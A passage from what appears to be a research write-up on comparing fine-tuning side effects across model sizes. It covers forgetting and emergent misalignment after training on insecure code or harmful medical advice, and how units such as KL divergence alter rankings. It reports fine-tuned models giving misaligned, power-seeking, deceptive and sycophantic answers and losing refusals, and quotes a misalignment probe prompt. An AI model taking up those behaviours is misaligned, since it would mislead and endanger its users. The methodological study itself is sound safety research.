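|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(student \|\| teacher) | 2.01 | 10.95% | 1.33 | 32.95% |
| KL(teacher \|\| student) | 2.64 | 54.10% | 1.49 | 94.10% |

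Update norm is a poor guide to how much a student learned, even within one model. Changing the objective made Qwen's update 31% larger, but Qwen recalled five times as many facts. Gemma recalled far more than Qwen with a smaller update. A third kind of student learned to combine known facts in new ways. Qwen's update for this skill had a norm of only 1.27 under the first objective, yet Qwen solved 77% of problems with an unfamiliar structure.

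Tang and Yang do not give the same norm for the supervised teachers. They compare the two kinds of training only by how far they moved the embeddings of the tokens that name the facts. In Qwen3-4B, these embeddings moved 0.042 to 0.063 in the supervised teacher and at most about 0.007 in any student. The supervised training also used a learning rate 33 times as high, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone.

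The norms also provide little evidence about the effect of model size. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 had the largest updates, with norms of 3.08 to 3.89 for factual training, but it comes from a different family and trained with batches half as large, so it took twice as many steps. The norms are absolute, and dividing them by the norms of the base weights could change their order.

### How to test a unit across model sizes

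A high $R^2$ in one model shows that a unit can predict how much different fine-tuned versions of that model forget, but not that the same reading means the same thing in a model of another size. Suppose forgetting rises by exactly 20 points per nat of KL in a small model and 10 points per nat in a large one. KL then predicts forgetting with an $R^2$ of 1 in each model, but at 1 nat the small model forgets twice as much. The large model may be less susceptible to forgetting, or 1 nat per reply may be a gentler change for it because it writes longer replies. The $R^2$ values do not show which explanation is correct.

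The existing studies don't settle whether these measures predict side effects across model sizes. The language-model $R^2$ in *RL's Razor* comes from a 3-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters but published KL only for their two smaller models, and they used a learning rate 20 times lower for the large ones. *CapTrack* mixed model families within each size group. Zhang and colleagues found that loss tracks emergent misalignment within one model at a time. Gao and colleagues came closest by comparing two policy sizes at equal KL, but they studied reward overoptimisation.

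A direct test would work as follows:

1. Take at least five sizes from one model family with a shared tokenizer, preferably with equal pretraining tokens per parameter.
2. Fine-tune every size on the same data with several methods and a wide range of learning rates, so that the doses overlap between sizes. Use 32-bit master weights and several random seeds.
3. At each checkpoint, record all four units and several side effects, such as forgetting, harmful answers and broad misalignment.
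4. For each unit, fit one curve of side effect against dose to all the sizes except one, and use it to predict the size left out. Repeat for every size.

The best unit would predict damage with the smallest errors for the model size left out of the fit, without consistently overestimating or underestimating damage to large models. Researchers would also need to account for different starting scores. On a test with four choices, a model that starts at 40% can lose only 15 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, while one that starts at 80% can lose 55.

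If the curves for different model sizes coincide, a dose in that unit predicts the same side effect at any size in the tested range. If they don't, the cause could be the unit or a real difference in susceptibility. Measuring several side effects helps show which. If multiplying the large model's doses by 2 lines up the curves for every side effect, the unit may understate the dose in large models. If the forgetting curves line up with a factor of 2 but the misalignment curves need a factor of 5, no single rescaling of the unit can line up both, and the models must differ in susceptibility to at least one of these side effects.

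A model that is more susceptible to everything would also need a single factor, so the experiment should include a change of known size. For example, researchers could find yes/no questions that every model answers "yes" half the time, then train each model to answer "yes" 80% of the time. Forward KL on those questions would be 0.22 nats for every model by definition. The experiment would have to test whether the two weight-based units also agree across models.

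An easier first step would be to reuse the Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned on the chemistry questions with supervised training. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between new accuracy and old skills was the same at every size. Their paper plots forgetting against accuracy on the new task. Plotting forgetting against each of KL, relative parameter change, spectral norm and loss reduction would show whether the three sizes fall on one curve for any of these measures.

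## How the choice of unit alters a comparison between model sizes

Even a unit that predicts side effects well can hide the difference between model sizes that a researcher wants to find. Fine-tuning might cause more side effects in large models partly because the same training changes their outputs more. If so, comparing small and large models at equal KL divergence removes that part of the difference.

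### What matching removes

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small and a large model with the same recipe. The small model ends up 0.2 nats from its base and forgets 20 percentage points per nat, so it loses 4 points. The table gives three possibilities for the large model:

| Large model's KL | Large model's forgetting per nat | Forgetting under the same recipe (small, large) | Forgetting at 0.2 nats (small, large) |
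|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 nats | 20 points | 4, 8 | 4, 4 |
| 0.4 nats | 15 points | 4, 6 | 4, 3 |
| 0.1 nats | 50 points | 4, 5 | 4, 10 |

In every row, the large model forgets more under the same recipe. Matching the models on KL instead removes the difference in the first row, reverses it in the second and enlarges it in the third.

In this example KL is what epidemiologists call a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator, or matching on it, can bias an estimate of the total effect in any direction. Researchers often assume that it only shrinks the estimate. In a simulated example, women with more education had a 2-percentage-point higher risk of breast cancer. More education also reduced smoking, which lowered their risk. Adjusting for smoking raised the gap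 to 13 points because it removed this protective route and left only the harmful ones.

Whether matching is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know. A developer who plans to use one recipe on models of every size needs the total effect, $R_N(D_N(s))$, and should not match on anything the recipe changes. A researcher who wants to know how susceptible each model is needs $R_N(D)$, which requires matching. The answer can then depend on the dose. In the second row, the small model forgets 1 point more than the large one at 0.2 nats and 2 points more at 0.4.

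How a researcher matches models by KL can introduce another bias. Suppose that long pretraining, like large size, makes a model's outputs change more under a given recipe, and that it also makes the model forget more at any given KL. If the researcher trains many models with one recipe and keeps only those that finish near 0.2 nats, the large models kept will tend to have had short pretraining, and will look robust because of it. Training every model over a range of doses avoids this, because each model then has a result at 0.2 nats.

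### What each kind of match compares

Each link in the chain from settings to side effects gives a researcher a different question to answer:

| What the researcher equalises | Question | Differences between sizes that still count |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Which model suffers more under this recipe? | All of them |
| Relative parameter change | Which suffers more when its weights have moved by the same fraction? | Direction of the update, curvature, and how harmful a given output change is |
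| Spectral norm | Which suffers more when the largest stretch in its layers is the same? | The same, plus how many directions the update uses |
| KL divergence | Which suffers more when its outputs have changed equally? | Which outputs changed, and how harmful those changes are |
| Loss reduction | Which suffers more after equal progress on the training data? | How much else changed while the model learned |

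Matching models on KL removes some differences between them that matching on loss reduction keeps. For example, if a large model needs half as much KL as a small one to reach the same loss, that advantage affects a comparison at equal loss reduction but not one at equal KL.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, compared model sizes in two of these ways. They first trained three Qwen3 models on 1,024 medical exam questions with the same settings. The smallest model lost the most accuracy on four other tests, with the average falling by 6.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 4.4 at 1.7 billion and 3.5 at 4 billion.

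On a second task, the three-way classification set C-STANCE, Cho and colleagues compared models that had gained similar amounts, between 6.0 and 7.8 points. The 0.6B model needed a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, three times the rate for the two 4B models. They caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the learning rates differed and one of the 4B models came from a newer generation. The difference in generation is a confounder, but different learning rates are a normal result of matching on task gain, since models of different sizes rarely learn the same amount at the same learning rate.

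The chemistry runs of Shenfeld and colleagues likewise compare model sizes at equal task gain, not at equal KL.

### Emergent misalignment in steps and in task progress

Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment shows how a change of unit can reverse a ranking. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on insecure code. Each open model trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples, using LoRA with rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$. They set each model's learning rate by "established scaling heuristics" but do not list the rates. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on secure code.

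They then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The misalignment score, which correlated with model size at 0.67, is the secure copy's average minus the insecure copy's.

For each run that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last safe checkpoint, meaning the latest one at which the two copies did not differ significantly. They report it in training steps and in task progress, which is the share of the run's total change in code security that had already happened:

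| Model | Last safe step in each run | Task progress at that step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 and 12 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the larger model, tolerates much less fine-tuning than Llama-3.1-70B when fine-tuning is measured in steps (8 against 28). It tolerates more when the unit is task progress, because it had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, while Llama had learned 87% by step 28. A researcher could therefore use the same runs to argue that the larger model is more fragile or more robust, depending on the unit.

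The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet their last safe steps are 8 and 36. These limits are close together when measured in task progress. Much of the difference in steps therefore seems to come from how quickly each model learned the task, which depends on both the learning rate and the model.

The table is too small to settle which model is more susceptible. Llama has one usable seed, and Qwen3-235B's two seeds differ by 12 steps and 21 percentage points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. The table also omits models that went through the whole run without becoming misaligned.

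Defining a safe checkpoint by statistical significance also adds noise, because significance depends on how much the scores vary as well as on the size of the gap. At the end of training, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 points with one seed, which counted as no effect because the p-value was 0.051. Qwen3-30B-Base had a gap of 1.00 with one seed, which counted as misalignment because the p-value was below 0.001.

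A checkpoint that passes this test may still have changed. When Schreiber and Goldstein told Qwen3-235B to be malicious, evil or insecure, the version from a safe checkpoint gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code version.

Task progress also means something different for each model, because Schreiber and Goldstein scale it to the model's own endpoint. Suppose one model's code security score falls from 90 to 30 during training and another's falls from 90 to 70. Both models finish at 100% task progress, although the first model's score fell three times as far.

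Schreiber and Goldstein's second experiment, on reckless medical advice, has the same problem with units. Here they report progress as a share of the run's total fall in training loss. All 12 open models became misaligned, most of them within a few steps. Six models had their last safe checkpoint at step 4, but their loss progress at that point ranged from 24.6% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to 72.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint came earlier than the Llama model's, at step 3, but at higher loss progress, 52.6%.

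Severity and onset can also relate differently to model size, as they did in the medical runs. Size correlated at 0.90 with misalignment at the end of training, but the 4-billion and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models passed their last safe checkpoints at almost the same loss progress, 49.2% and 51.1%.

### How much a learning rate can change the ranking

The correlation of 0.67 describes what happens when someone fine-tunes each model with Schreiber and Goldstein's heuristic. It does not show that large models are more susceptible at a matched dose, because the heuristic may have given them more or less fine-tuning than small models.

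Their experiment with GPT-4o suggests how much this could matter. Cutting its learning rate to 0.03 times the default reduced the misalignment score from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Among the 13 models, that would move GPT-4o from the second most misaligned to the sixth. (Another table in the paper implies an initial score of 1.34, which would put it fourth.)

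The correlation also depends on the largest models, as Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, it is only about 0.3 when calculated from their published scores.

Dickson found the opposite trend in 2025. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the correlation between size and misalignment among models of 1 to 32 billion parameters was −0.63, so larger models tended to be less misaligned. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only a 49.2% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

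Misalignment was also rare in Dickson's nine models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports their average rates as 0.68% after insecure-code training and 0.07% before it. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, so a ranking of models by rates this low is likely to be unreliable. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that both results could be right if emergent misalignment appears consistently only above 200 billion parameters.

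A third study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), used identical settings for every model. It trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. It measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and divided each increase by the largest increase possible. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

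Average scores showed no clear relationship with model size. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 had the highest, 0.57, compared with 0.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it dropped 6.7 points on capability tests. Differences within families were small. Qwen3 scored 0.24 at 8 billion parameters and 0.20 at 32 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 0.22 at both 4 and 12 billion. Each combination of model and dataset was trained with only one seed.

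Identical settings may have produced very different fine-tuning strengths in this study. LoRA did not adapt the component that mixes information between tokens in 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less effect on this model. Its score of 0.001 may therefore not reflect near-complete resistance to the harmful data. Measuring its KL divergence on the training prompts would help to show whether it resisted the data or barely changed.

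Studies that report the same LoRA settings may still scale the update differently. Domingues and colleagues also used a rank of 32 and an $\alpha$ of 64, but they multiplied $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, which is 11.3, instead of the usual $\alpha/r$, which is 2. If a paper gives only this rank and $\alpha$, the multiplier is uncertain by a factor of almost six.

Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize studies that rank datasets by how much misalignment they cause, because many of these studies overlook the effect of the learning rate.

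### Training on harmless data as a control

Fine-tuning on harmless data also has side effects, so a researcher who studies harmful data needs to know how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. To separate the two, Kaplan's study takes 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and fine-tunes models on mixtures that range from entirely correct to entirely harmful. The harmful share, which Kaplan calls the dose, varies between runs, while the questions, the number of examples and the training settings stay the same.

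Training on only correct answers, which serves as the control, also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. After learning correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points, and that of Qwen3.5-9B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points. These figures come from only 35 requests, and Kaplan treats them as exploratory. Still, using the original models as the baseline would have meant attributing to harmful advice some damage that correct advice also causes.

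Adding a control can change which models appear vulnerable. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change. When they compared the insecure copies with the secure-code controls, the correlation was −0.15 and not significant. Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, not just from training on insecure code.

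The control should differ from the harmful data only in its answers. Domingues and colleagues had controls with the same prompts for 12 of their 13 datasets. The exception was insecure code, whose secure counterpart shares less than 5% of its prompts.

Training on harmful answers and on correct ones with the same settings does not guarantee equal doses, because harmful answers may surprise the model more and so change it more. A researcher can check this by measuring both runs in all four units, then comparing them once at equal settings and once at equal doses. If harmful answers cause damage partly by changing the outputs more, matching the control on KL will remove that part of the effect from the comparison, as it can when comparing model sizes.

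Kaplan's results also show that the testing conditions must be the same for every model. Qwen3.5-9B trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost identical to the control when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same model's share of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower on questions about seeking resources or power for itself. If a researcher tested a small model without reasoning and a large one with it, the large model could look much more resistant for that reason alone.

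### Reading forgetting beside new learning

Cho and colleagues' learning-rate sweeps show why one run per model is not enough. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 C-STANCE examples at five learning rates and measured accuracy on the new task and on four other tests. They also recorded retention, the share of previously correct answers that were still correct after training. The figures are averages of two seeds:

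| Learning rate | Change on the new task | Average change on the other tests | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.0 points | −0.1 points | 97.0% |
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | +3.3 points | −0.7 points | 94.7% |
| $10^{-6}$ | +10.5 points | −2.0 points | 89.6% |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | +9.7 points | −3.0 points | 82.2% |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.1 points | −28.0 points | 32.9% |

Three of the learning rates produced gains of about 10 to 12 points, but retention at those rates ranged from 82% to 97%. Similar gains can therefore come with different amounts of forgetting, so a researcher could make this model look robust or fragile next to a larger one by choosing its learning rate. At the highest rate, the model lost two-thirds of its old correct answers and also got worse at the new task, so judged by task gain alone, it would seem to have received no fine-tuning.

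Retention also shows losses that don't appear in average accuracy. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions, 3.56% of its answers on the four other tests changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right, so its average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) is a precedent for recording KL in learning-rate sweeps at more than one model size. It plots forgetting against forward KL for Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters after reinforcement learning at a range of learning rates. In the study's own 1.2-billion-parameter models, a larger KL generally came with a larger rise in loss on earlier training data, but changes in benchmark scores were less consistent. The optimiser Muon needed a higher learning rate than AdamW to produce a similar KL, so learning rate would not have been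 a common scale for comparing the two.

### A procedure for comparing sizes at matched doses

The runs that would test the units themselves can also provide a comparison between model sizes:

1. Fine-tune every model at several learning rates and seeds, and record all four units and the side effects at frequent checkpoints, especially early in training.
2. Repeat the runs with harmless answers to the same prompts.
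3. For each unit, choose several doses that every model reached. Estimate each model's side effects at those doses by interpolating between checkpoints, and subtract the control's side effects at the same dose.
4. Rank the models in each unit and under equal training settings, and report whether the ranking changes.

Suppose a researcher obtains these results for two models, with forgetting already adjusted for the control:

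| Model and checkpoint | Relative parameter change | Relative spectral norm | Forward KL | Share of achievable loss reduction | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.05 nats | 40% | 2 points |
| Small, second | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.15 nats | 70% | 6 points |
| Small, third | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.30 nats | 90% | 10 points |
| Large, first | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.10 nats | 60% | 3 points |
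| Large, second | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.30 nats | 90% | 9 points |
| Large, third | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.50 nats | 100% | 14 points |

At its second checkpoint, the small model has forgotten 6 points. The large model has forgotten 9 points at the same relative parameter change (0.4%), but only 3 at the same spectral norm (0.8%). The small model's KL of 0.15 nats and loss reduction of 70% fall a quarter and a third of the way between the large model's first two checkpoints, which gives estimates of 4.5 and 5 points. The large model therefore looks more susceptible to forgetting by relative parameter change and less susceptible by the other three units.

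Interpolation works only where the models' doses overlap. If the large model's first checkpoint is at 0.5 nats and the small model never gets past 0.3, the researcher needs earlier checkpoints or lower learning rates rather than an extrapolated curve. When different learning rates lead to different side effects at the same dose, as in Cho and colleagues' sweep, the researcher should report the range of side effects for each model. If the ranges overlap, the models have no clear order in that unit.

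A fixed effect size is a better threshold for the onset of a side effect than statistical significance. For example, a researcher could record the dose at which forgetting reaches 5 points, with a confidence interval. When no change is detectable, Kaplan reports the largest change consistent with the data. For the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers and tested with reasoning on, that limit was 3 percentage points in either direction. For some Llama comparisons, the data could not rule out a change of 5 points.

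If the models rank the same in every unit and under equal settings, the choice of unit does not affect the conclusion. Otherwise, the researcher should name the unit in the conclusion. In the worked example, the researcher would write that the large model forgot more at equal relative parameter change but less at equal KL, instead of calling either model more susceptible without qualification.
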